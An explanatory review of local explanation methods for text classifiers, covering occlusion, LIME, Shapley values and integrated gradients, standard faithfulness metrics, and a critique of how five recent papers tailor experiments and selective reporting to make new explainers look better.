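# Fair comparison of local explanation methods for text classifiers

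## Text classifiers, local explanations and the scores used to judge them

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters and models that sort news stories by subject or film reviews by whether the critic liked the film. The model computes a probability for each class and outputs the most probable one. Most strong classifiers are neural networks, which turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called an embedding, then pass the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic. A person can inspect all of this arithmetic, but there is far too much of it to work out from it why the model chose a class.

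The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of film-review snippets, contains the sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which is labelled negative. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words one at a time from sentences like this and recorded how a neural classifier's output changed. "Revelatory" got a score of −0.90, where a negative score means that the classifier did better at finding the right label without the word. The word praises one part of a film that the sentence otherwise criticizes, and Li and colleagues list such concessive sentences among the patterns that lead these models to make errors.

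A local explanation is an account of why a model gave its output for one particular input. A method that produces local explanations is called an explainer. Most explainers return attribution scores, which give each word or token a number for how much it contributed to the prediction.

People want local explanations because a classifier can do well on test data for bad reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

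The problem there is obvious, but it is much harder to know what to conclude when two explainers disagree about words that all look sensible. Such disagreements are common because researchers have proposed dozens of explainers over the past decade, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A few of these explainers recur across studies of text classifiers.

### How the main explainers compute a score

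f(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted class for text x, and n is the number of words in x.

Occlusion is the simplest explainer. Delete one word, run the classifier again and take the difference:

occlusion score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Occlusion needs n + 1 runs for a text of n words, and it scores each word with all the other words still in place. There are several ways to remove a word. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) delete it. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) replace it with a baseline token with the value zero. Other researchers use a mask token or have a language model fill the gap. Settings like these make up an explainer's configuration, and because they vary, two research teams can both run occlusion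 and get different scores for the same prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain any classifier, neural or not, by imitating it near one text with a model simple enough to read. LIME first reduces the text to a list of ones, one for each distinct word. Then it makes many damaged copies. For each copy it draws at random how many words to keep and which, and writes a zero for every word that it drops. The classifier scores every copy. Copies close to the original count for more, with the weight

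π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the cosine distance between the copy z and the original x, and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. Finally LIME fits a linear model g to the classifier's outputs by minimising the weighted squared error over all the copies,

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

while allowing at most K words a non-zero coefficient. It picks the K words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. The coefficients are the attribution scores. The user has to choose σ, K and the number of copies, and since the copies are random, two runs with the same settings can differ a little. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if the classifier is far from linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find.

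Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out a team's winnings among its players. In this setting the words are the players and the classifier's output is the winnings. Let v(S) be the output when only the words in the set S are present. The Shapley value of word i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in S. The second bracket is what word i adds when it joins S. The first is the chance that exactly the words of S come before word i if all n words arrive in a random order. So φ(i) is the average gain from adding word i, over all the orders in which one could assemble the text.

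Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named their version SHAP. They consider all explainers whose scores are the coefficients of a linear formula over present and absent words, and prove that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the scores plus a base value add up to the model's output. Second, a word missing from the input scores zero. Third, a word's score does not fall if the model changes so that the word's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other words are present.

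The proof takes v as given, but someone must still choose how to define the output "when only the words in S are present", and that choice changes the scores. Most classifiers cannot take a text with missing words as input. SHAP defines v(S) as the expected output given the known words, then approximates that expectation, for instance by treating the features as independent. Other versions replace the absent words with fixed reference values.

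Cost is the other difficulty. The exact sum needs an output for each of the 2ⁿ sets of words. For a sentence of 19 words, the average length in Zhou and Shah's data, that is 524,288 runs of the classifier, so in practice people sample. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose recipe, is LIME with different settings. It has no penalty on the number of words, and a copy that keeps k of the n words gets the weight

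(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. These weights are high for copies that keep nearly every word and just as high for copies that keep hardly any, whereas LIME's weights fall off with distance from the full text. Run over all possible copies, the regression returns the Shapley values exactly.

The remaining explainers need access to the network's derivatives. The plain gradient, which many papers call saliency, is the rate at which the output changes as a word's embedding moves slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the embedding itself, much as one would multiply a coefficient by a feature's value in a linear model:

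gradient = ∂f/∂xᵢ
gradient times input = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Either takes roughly one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is far cheaper than scoring thousands of damaged copies.

An embedding typically has hundreds of dimensions, so each word has hundreds of derivatives that must be combined into one score. Atanasova and colleagues use the two most common ways of combining them, the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Unlike the mean, the L2 norm is never negative, so it cannot show that a word counted against the prediction. Papers also differ in which output they differentiate. Zhou and Shah take the gradient of the logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability, while others take the gradient of the probability.

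A deeper problem with gradients is that they describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened. An explainer based on that slope assigns almost no importance to x, even though x produced the whole change.

Integrated gradients is the repair that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed. Pick a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. Go in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and add up the gradients on the way:

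IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps usually approximates the integral well enough. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so the feature in the flattening-curve example gets the full 0.993. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero, although no real text corresponds to that input. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a complete lack of importance.

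Integrated gradients attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second changes. Both results are correct, since each divides up the change in f from its own baseline. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplies four sets of axioms that each single it out within a stated class of methods.

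Some local explanations are rules or altered texts rather than lists of scores. Anchors, a rule-based explainer, produces a condition on the input, such as the presence of certain words, under which the prediction stays the same with high probability. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of the text that gets a different prediction.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose an explainer gives "flat" the highest score in the Michelle Williams review. That looks reasonable, but it is no evidence that the classifier used the word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that plausibility and faithfulness should be kept separate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and researchers often measure it by how closely the explanation matches words that people marked. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation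 reflects what the model did, and an explanation can have either quality without the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, will assume the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

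Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not ask people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that showing that people make better decisions with explanations is not enough to show that the explanations are faithful. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the classifier when it was right and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its decision.

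They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and it is always possible to find some input where the two disagree. Researchers therefore need to measure how faithful an explanation is.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Overlap between those passages and an explainer's top-scored words measures plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues proposed separate metrics for faithfulness, which have become standard.

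### The standard faithfulness metrics

The true explanation of a neural network's decision is unknown, so an explainer's scores can't be checked against it. The usual metrics instead assume that if a word mattered to the decision, changing it should change the output. Researchers therefore perturb the input, for example by deleting, masking or replacing words, and measure how the output changes.

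Let r be the top-scored words of text x. DeYoung and colleagues define

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)
sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

where f stays the probability of the class that the model predicted on the full text, even if the shortened text would get a different decision. Suppose the probability is 0.95 for the full text, 0.40 without the top-scored words and 0.90 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness is better, because the classifier lost something it needed. Lower sufficiency is better, because the words kept were nearly enough (the name is unfortunate, as a low "sufficiency" means that the words suffice). Either number can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident after losing the words that supposedly drove its decision.

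How many words belong in r? One answer in ERASER is the average number that people marked in the dataset. The other is to try several cut-offs and average. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x without the top-scored tokens up to cut-off k) ]

Here B is the set of five cut-offs and k runs from 0 to 5, with no tokens removed at k = 0. The sufficiency version keeps the top-scored tokens instead of removing them.

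Other papers use the same names for slightly different formulas. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses the same five cut-offs but divides the sum by five, where the ERASER formula divides by six. If the probability falls by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 at the five cut-offs, comprehensiveness is 0.26 by the first formula and 0.22 by the ERASER formula. Zhou and Shah remove words one at a time until none are left and average over every step, which gives a different value again. These differences do no harm within a single study, but they make figures from different papers hard to compare. The choice of classifier also makes comparison hard, so DeYoung and colleagues report the result for random scores next to the result for each explainer.

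Two further metrics leave the probabilities aside and count only changes of decision.

- **Decision flip by most informative token.** Remove the one token with the highest score. The metric is 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 if it does not. Its average over a dataset is the share of decisions that flipped, and higher is better.
- **Decision flip by fraction of tokens.** Remove tokens from the highest score downwards until the predicted class changes. The metric is k/n, where k is the number of tokens removed by then and n the length of the text, or 1 if the class never changes. Lower is better.

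DeYoung and colleagues say their metrics may not be the best, and Chan and colleagues found that metrics in this family can contradict one another.

### A review with two correct explanations

A toy classifier shows how explainers come to disagree. It outputs P(positive) = 0.9 if the text contains "great" or "superb", and 0.5 otherwise. The text "A great, superb film" contains both words, so the output is 0.9.

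Occlusion gives every word in the review a score of 0. Removing "great" leaves "superb" in the text, so the output stays at 0.9 and the score of "great" is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The same goes for "superb", and "a" and "film" never affect the output.

The Shapley values of "a" and "film" are again 0, since adding them never changes the output. Only the order of "great" and "superb" matters. If "great" is added before "superb", it raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. If it is added after "superb", the output is already 0.9 and the gain is 0. Averaging the two gains gives "great" a Shapley value of 0.2. "Superb" gets 0.2 by the same reasoning, and the two values add up to 0.4, the difference in output between this review and one with neither word.

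Both explainers are correct by their own definitions. Removing either word alone would change nothing, and each word contributes 0.2 on average across the orders in which the words can be added. So two explainers can return different scores without either being broken.

The other explainers agree with occlusion, agree with the Shapley values, or fall between the two. The rule has no gradient when words are either present or absent, but a smooth version does. If g and s run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for the two words, one such version is f = 0.9 − 0.4(1 − g)(1 − s). Its slope in g is 0.4(1 − s), which is 0 when both words are present, so the plain gradient and gradient times input agree with occlusion. Integrated gradients, starting from a baseline with neither word, averages the slope along the path to the full text and gives each word 0.2, as the Shapley values do. LIME's scores depend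 on its weights. With "a" and "film" kept in place, there are four possible copies of the text. If all four count equally, each of the two words gets 0.2. If the full text has weight 1, each copy missing one word has weight 0.5 and the copy missing both has weight 0.1, each word gets 0.08.

The occlusion scores in this example show whether one of the words would have been enough, and the Shapley values do not. When either word is enough for the classifier to reach 0.9, occlusion gives both words zero, which seems a poor explanation of a confident prediction. If the classifier instead needs both words to reach 0.9, occlusion gives each word 0.4. The Shapley values are 0.2 each under both rules. However, the occlusion scores under the second rule add up to 0.8, twice the change there is to account for. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that explanations of this kind assume that the parts of an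 input contribute independently of each other. "Great" and "superb" do not contribute independently under either rule, so a single number per word has to leave something out, and the explainers differ in what they leave out.

Axioms do not obviously settle which explanation method is better. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of confused the effects of unnatural altered inputs, faults in the model and faults in the explainer. But they concede that Shapley values satisfy the same axioms as integrated gradients if averaging over several paths is allowed, and that the two methods can still disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x₁, while the Shapley method splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. They call a preference between these results "somewhat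 subjective".

On the toy review, the comprehensiveness comparison depends on how many words are removed. Removing only the top-scored word leaves the output at 0.9 whichever word it is, so every explainer scores 0. When the top two words are removed, the Shapley ranking scores 0.4. Occlusion ties all four words at zero, so if the software breaks ties at random, "great" and "superb" take the top two places in only one case out of six. The Shapley values therefore do better when two words are removed, but both explainers follow their definitions exactly, which leaves open what test could show that one is better.

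## What papers test when they introduce a new explainer

A tailored experiment is a test in which an explainer's inventors chose the data, the classifier, the metric or the competing methods. Nearly every paper that introduces an explainer contains one, because the inventors are usually the first to test their own work and have to make these choices themselves.

Whether it matters that authors choose their own tests depends on what they conclude. If they conclude that their explainer runs faster than LIME, they can time both on the same texts. This is a legitimate way to test a specific property, because the result bears directly on the claim even though they picked the texts. If they conclude that their explainer is more faithful than existing ones, the claim covers every classifier, dataset and configuration that a user might care about, but the evidence comes from the few they picked.

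### Evaluation practice up to 2020

For a long time, the more basic complaint was that authors hardly tested their explainers. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) found 312 papers that introduced a way of explaining models at twelve leading computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020. The papers cover all kinds of data, and most of the methods explain single predictions. About one paper in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few sensible-looking examples that the authors may have cherry-picked, so at most about two thirds reported a quantitative test, a user study or both. About one in five included a user study.

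Evaluation was worse in language processing. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers from the main language-processing conferences of the preceding seven years. Thirty-two had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a discussion of whether some examples agree with human intuition. Twelve compared explanations with a ground truth, and nine asked people to judge them. Some papers count in more than one of these groups. The 50 papers also cover tasks other than classification, such as question answering.

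Both surveys cover a period that ended in 2020. The five papers below, from 2025 and January 2026, all report numerical comparisons with named rivals. They are examples, not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common any practice is today.

### Five new explainers and their tests

Two of the explainers use the internal computations of transformers, the family of neural networks that includes the language model BERT, which researchers often adapt into a classifier. A transformer recomputes each token's embedding layer by layer, and its attention weights set how much each token draws on the others. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) treats such weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that can pass from the output back to the input. A token's score is the flow that reaches it. In AGF, the paper's best variant, each capacity is an attention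 weight times its gradient, with negative products set to zero.

*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) starts from activations, the numbers that each layer computes for a token. It subtracts the activations of a reference text for which the classifier gives the predicted class a probability near zero, then weights the difference by gradients and attention. The subtraction should remove whatever is unrelated to the predicted class.

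*PLEX* and *DeepFaith* each train a second network to produce scores in a single pass. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) trains its network to copy the scores that LIME or SHAP gave to about 400 sentences per class. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) first trains its network to imitate a selection of explanations from existing explainers, then shifts to optimising a measure of faithfulness directly.

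*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's linear model but changes how the texts are altered. LIME deletes words, which leaves fragments like "movie bad" that don't resemble the classifier's training data. LIME-LLM has a large language model fill the gaps so that each altered text reads naturally.

| Explainer | Classifiers and datasets | Rivals and their configurations | Metrics |
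|---|---|---|---|
| AGF, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht | BERT; reviews from SST-2, IMDB, Yelp and Amazon; AG News | Eight explainers that use attention, gradients or relevance propagation; LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, settings not given | AOPC and log-odds, masking 10% to 90% of tokens from the top or the bottom; accuracy, F1, precision and recall after masking |
| Contrast-CAT, Han and colleagues | BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama-2; the same five datasets | Eleven explainers that use attention, relevance propagation or activations (four or five on classifiers other than BERT); no LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients | AOPC and log-odds, removing tokens from the top or the bottom |
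| PLEX, Rahulamathavan and colleagues | Two BERT and two RoBERTa models; emotion, fake news, COVID-19 fake news, depression | LIME and SHAP, with 256 to 8,192 altered texts in the speed test | Fall in accuracy after removing the top one to four words; agreement with LIME and SHAP; running cost |
| DeepFaith (text tasks), Guo and colleagues | An LSTM (an older type of network) and a transformer; IMDb, AG News | Eight, including occlusion, integrated gradients with 20 steps, and LIME and Kernel SHAP with 10 samples | Average rank over ten faithfulness metrics |
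| LIME-LLM, Mihaila and colleagues | BERT; 50 texts each from SST-2, CoLA (grammar) and HateXplain (hate speech) | LIME with default settings, SHAP, integrated gradients, and LLiMe, which paraphrases the text | Match with words that people marked |

The log-odds metric is the average of log(probability after masking / probability before). When the top-scored tokens go first, a lower value is better.

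### Who wins, and by how much

| Explainer | Reported result | Where it does not win | Fitted to something close to the metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGF, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht | Best AOPC and log-odds on four of five datasets | Yelp; best F1 on no dataset | No |
| Contrast-CAT, Han and colleagues | Best in nearly every comparison | Bottom-first removal: AOPC for Llama-2 on Amazon, both metrics for DistilBERT on AG News | Yes, through a deletion filter |
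| PLEX, Rahulamathavan and colleagues | Much faster than LIME and SHAP, with a similar fall in accuracy | Mostly matches its rivals on word removal | Trained to copy the rivals, then scored on agreement with them |
| DeepFaith, Guo and colleagues | Best or joint best average rank on all four text tasks | Ties on AG News; many single metrics | Yes, in both stages of training |
| LIME-LLM, Mihaila and colleagues | Best ROC-AUC on all three datasets | No losses on ROC-AUC | Prompts tuned on texts with marked words |

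AGF has a large lead on IMDB, where its AOPC is 0.498 and the best outside method's is 0.371. Its leads are narrow on Amazon (0.439 to 0.434) and AG News (0.398 to 0.393). On Yelp, AGF ranks third of 14 on AOPC and sixth on log-odds when the top-ranked tokens are removed first. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report this in their main results, and the win they claim from their significance test also excludes Yelp. They suggest that slang and typing errors in Yelp reviews caused the weaker result, but they report no experiment that tests this.

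They also masked the top-scored tokens and measured the classifier's F1, where a lower value means the explainer found more of what the classifier needed. AGF does not get the lowest F1 on any of the five datasets. On IMDB it comes second to GF, a related variant, but on Yelp it gets 0.70, while TransAtt, a relevance-propagation explainer, gets 0.62. They treat these results as confirming the AOPC results, which seems too strong a conclusion.

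The AGF and Contrast-CAT papers overlap enough for a rough cross-check. Both teams ran AttCAT, which combines activations, gradients and attention, on BERT classifiers for IMDB reviews, starting from its inventors' code. AttCAT's AOPC is 0.371 in Azarkhalili and Libbrecht and 0.644 in Han and colleagues, well above AGF's winning score of 0.498. The gap need not be a mistake, since the teams may have used different BERT models and they describe different ways of removing tokens. The log-odds figures are harder to reconcile, because both papers print the same formula but one reports only negative values and the other only positive ones. Neither team tested the other's explainer, so it remains unknown which of the two is better.

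DeepFaith has the best average rank on IMDb reviews for both classifiers. On AG News it ties with occlusion, one of the simplest explainers, at 2.9 for the LSTM and 2.7 for the transformer. With the transformer, occlusion beats it on six of the ten AG News metrics. LIME and Kernel SHAP were unlikely to do well because Guo and colleagues gave each method only ten altered copies of a text, for inputs of 128 to 500 tokens, and ten copies are too few to separate the effects of a hundred words. The PLEX speed test used at least 256 copies.

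Mihaila and colleagues score LIME-LLM and the other explainers by how closely each one matches the words that humans marked. This measures plausibility, but they present the results as evidence of fidelity and faithfulness, the confusion that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. The main metric, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, so random scores get 0.5. On SST-2, LIME-LLM gets 0.681 and integrated gradients gets 0.665, a small difference for a test of 50 texts.

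LIME-LLM scores 0.598 on CoLA, which the paper describes as 135% better than LIME. LIME's score is therefore about 0.25, far worse than random. Reversing the sign of every LIME score would raise that to about 0.75, well above LIME-LLM. The scores may have had the wrong sign, for instance because LIME was explaining the opposite class. I would want that ruled out before counting this as a win for LIME-LLM.

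### Explainers fitted to their own tests

DeepFaith is the clearest case of an explainer whose training target resembles the metrics that judge it. One of its ten metrics is faithfulness correlation. Take many sets I of tokens from a text x. For each set, add up the scores of its tokens, and measure how much the output changes when those tokens are removed. The metric is the correlation between the two:

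FC = corr over sets I of ( Σ sᵢ for i in I , change from f(x) to f(x without I) )

Guo and colleagues first train the network to imitate only explanations that passed a threshold on all ten metrics. They then train it with the loss −FC, averaged over the training texts. Three of the other metrics have the same form as FC but differ in which sets and texts they use.

The justification given is a theorem that if some scores achieve the best possible correlation for every choice of removed sets, then ranking tokens by those scores is also optimal on the remaining six metrics. But such scores often do not exist. For example, a classifier's output might fall only if it loses both A and B, or both C and D. The scores would then have to make A + B and C + D each larger than both A + C and B + D. That is impossible, because A + B and C + D together have the same total as A + C and B + D together.

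Despite the resemblance, DeepFaith loses to at least one rival on all four correlation metrics for the LSTM on IMDb reviews, while it comes first on four of the other six metrics. On infidelity, one of the four correlation metrics, it gets 0.038 and integrated gradients gets 0.324. So the shared formula does not explain the overall win by itself. The result is still weak as independent evidence, because all ten metrics influenced the training.

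Contrast-CAT needs no training, but it filters its scores each time it explains a text. It computes one set of scores for each of 30 reference texts. For each set, it removes the top-scored tokens one by one and records how far the predicted class's probability falls. It discards every set whose average fall is less than one standard deviation above the mean, then averages the rest. The filter therefore selects sets by nearly the same quantity that AOPC measures.

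In Han and colleagues' results with BERT, Contrast-CAT's AOPC averages 0.696 over four datasets with the filter and 0.556 without it. The best rival on each dataset averages 0.540, so most of the lead comes from the filter. With a looser filter, which discards only sets more than one standard deviation below the mean, Contrast-CAT scores slightly lower than its rival TIS on Amazon, at 0.557 to 0.560. Running a deletion test on a text before explaining it is a good idea, but the rivals were tested without that step.

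The evaluation of PLEX is circular. Rahulamathavan and colleagues train it on LIME and SHAP scores and then count agreement with LIME and SHAP in its favour. Agreement shows that the copying worked, but not that the explanations are correct, since a good copy of LIME would repeat LIME's errors. The copying also worked less well than the "more than 92%" in the abstract suggests. On the emotion task, PLEX and LIME pick the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top two words overlap by 55% and their top three by about 50%. The higher figures come from checking whether scores have the same sign. On the depression task, the signs match for over 75% of all words, and for 91% once words with scores below 0.01 are left out.

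LIME-LLM is a milder case. It tuned its instructions to the language model on separate development texts with marked words, and froze the instructions before the final test. This is ordinary good practice for a new system, but LIME ran with its default settings. For SST-2 and CoLA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the development texts and also fills the gaps in LIME-LLM, but people marked the texts in the final test.

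### The case for tailored experiments

New explainers often address something that older tests do not measure. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht started from a flaw in an earlier explainer, Attention Flow: several flows can tie for the largest, so the same classifier and text can yield different scores. They built the flow network in two equivalent ways and found that the scores differed for every sentence they tried. Their own version adds a penalty that leaves only one best flow, and on their example sentence the two networks gave identical scores. AOPC would have missed the flaw because it evaluates one set of scores without showing whether others were possible. Detecting the flaw therefore required a new test, and the researchers who had noticed it were the obvious people to design one.

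LIME-LLM raises a similar point about the standard metrics. Comprehensiveness is measured by deleting words, so it relies on the classifier's output for the kind of broken text that Mihaila and colleagues distrust. Authors who think such outputs are unreliable can reasonably ask for another test, even if comparing explanations with human-marked words is a poor substitute.

There is no agreed standard test for new explainers. Nauta and colleagues note that the best way to evaluate an explanation could depend on the application, the type of explanation, the data, and the user's background knowledge and question. An explainer meant for quick checks of thousands of posts might need a different test from one meant for a single medical decision.

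There are also practical reasons to test a new explainer against a few rivals in tailored experiments. No team can run dozens of rivals on every classifier, and some rivals don't work with some classifiers. TIS, for example, does not apply to GPT-2 or Llama-2. Inventors know where their idea should help, so they are good at finding the conditions where it does. A narrow set of rivals can also be more informative than a broad one. AttCAT shares most of its parts with Contrast-CAT, so comparing the two is more informative about the value of subtracting a reference than a comparison with LIME would be. Tailored experiments can also produce evidence against a paper's own main claim, as the Yelp results and the deletion-filter figures did here.

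I think this defence succeeds for specific properties. PLEX explains a short sentence in 0.52 seconds, while LIME and SHAP take 5.67 seconds with 256 altered texts. Preparing PLEX with LIME's scores takes about seven hours per task, so it saves time only after roughly 5,000 short sentences. Readers can decide from these numbers whether PLEX is worth using, and it hardly matters that its inventors chose the sentences.

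Even a specific property needs checking. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that their scores are Shapley values, but their proof defines the value of a set of tokens as the sum of the tokens' flows, whereas SHAP would use the classifier's output. When value is defined as a sum of scores, any list of scores consists of Shapley values.

This defence does not cover general claims of superiority. To test whether subtracting a reference helps, Han and colleagues replaced their chosen references with random ones, and AOPC on SST-2 fell from 0.654 to 0.433. With references from the same class as the text, it fell to 0.089. They do not make clear whether these versions kept the deletion filter, and if not, its absence could account for part of the gap. This is still the right sort of test for their idea, but it does not support their claim that Contrast-CAT "consistently outperforms" the state of the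 art, because they did not run LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients.

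## How an author's choices can make a new explainer look better

When authors report that their own explainer beats its rivals, the lead is probably too large. The argument for this does not depend on anyone cheating. It has three premises:

1. Authors have many free choices when they design a test.
2. They see results while they are still choosing.
3. They report the choices that worked.

If all three hold, the advantage that authors report will on average exceed the advantage that their explainer has in general.

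Even a modest study with five datasets, three classifiers, four metrics and two ways of removing words has 5 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 120 possible tests. Authors also choose the competing methods, how to configure them, and the final version of their own method. Some of these choices matter far more than others. When Atanasova and colleagues tested gradient times input, it scored 0.161 with the mean and 0.163 with the L2 norm on one measure, but 0.502 and 0.394 on another.

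Building a method takes trial and error, so authors see results early. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, describe how this can lead honest researchers to drop a dataset. The researchers' method does badly on it, they notice that the dataset has some unusual property, and they exclude it for that reason, although they hadn't listed the property as a reason for exclusion beforehand. Researchers may also tune a preferred method more carefully and fix its bugs more eagerly, because they are quicker to suspect a programming error when their own explainer scores badly than when a rival does.

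Leaving out what did not work can be innocent too. Space is short, a failed variant seems uninteresting, and reviewers expect a new method to win. But consider what happens to the numbers:

observed advantage = true advantage + luck

Luck here means anything that helped the method in this test but would not help it in most others, such as a dataset whose sentences happen to suit it. Luck averages out to zero over all the tests that the authors could have run, but it is positive on average among the tests with the highest observed advantage, because luck is part of the reason their observed advantage was so high.

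The argument does not apply to authors who fix every choice before the first run or who report everything they tried. Other authors sometimes choose conditions in which their explainer really is better, not just ones in which it won by chance. The result then misleads only readers who assume it holds under other conditions.

### The size of the effect

Suppose that five explainers are equally good, so that each has a one in five chance of ranking first on any test, and that the results of different tests are independent. The probability that a given explainer ranks first on at least one of ten tests is

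1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Its probability of ranking first on at least three of twelve tests is

1 − (0.8¹² + 12 · 0.2 · 0.8¹¹ + 66 · 0.2² · 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.44

An author who runs twelve tests on an average explainer has a 44% chance of finding at least three where it ranks first, and could then report only those three in a table.

Authors can also choose among versions of their own method. If ten variants are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the highest-scoring one will on average beat the mean of the ten by about 1.5 standard deviations of that noise. The gain grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 0.85 standard deviations for three to 2.5 for a hundred.

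Rivals can also get lucky, and a new explainer has to beat whichever of them scored best. An author who enters one version against eleven equally good rivals has a 1 in 12 chance of coming first, or 8%. If the author privately tries ten versions, the chance that one of them comes first rises to 10 in 21, or 48%. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht entered three variants of their own against eleven other explainers, which would give them a 21% chance if all fourteen were equally good. They reported all three, so readers can account for this advantage.

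Real results are correlated, which usually weakens the effect. If ten tests always agreed on the winner, the 89% would fall to 20%. If they amounted to only three independent tests, it would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Variants of one method share most of their code, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. When every pair of variants has correlation ρ, the gain from picking the best of ten is

1.54 · √(1 − ρ)

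standard deviations, which is 1.09 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.49 for a correlation of 0.9.

Correlation between tests can also make several lucky wins more likely. Suppose that the twelve tests are four datasets with three metrics each, and that the three metrics always agree. Winning on one dataset then brings three first places. The probability of at least three first places out of twelve becomes 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, compared with 44% for independent tests. The three wins also appear to confirm one another, although they all come from the same lucky result.

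This matters more when an explainer's lead is small. If chance typically changed an explainer's AOPC by 0.01, it could easily account for AGF's leads of 0.005 on Amazon and AG News, but it would be unlikely to account for the lead of 0.127 on IMDB. Testing on more reviews from the same site removes only part of this chance variation, because some of it comes from the choice of site and classifier.

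### Choosing until a method wins

In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a prediction method, AINET, and set out to make it look good. AINET is a variation on the elastic net, a standard form of regression, and they had no reason to expect it to predict any better. Before running anything, they registered a plan for comparing it with established methods on simulated data. Under that plan, AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net and no better than logistic regression.

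Then they altered the simulated data so that only a few variables mattered and one of them had a non-linear effect, and found conditions in which AINET beat logistic regression. They removed the elastic net from the comparison. Finally, they reported only conditions and rivals that made AINET look like an improvement. An author could defend each of these steps in a sentence or two. The experiment shows that such steps are enough to make a method look better than its rivals, but not how often researchers take them.

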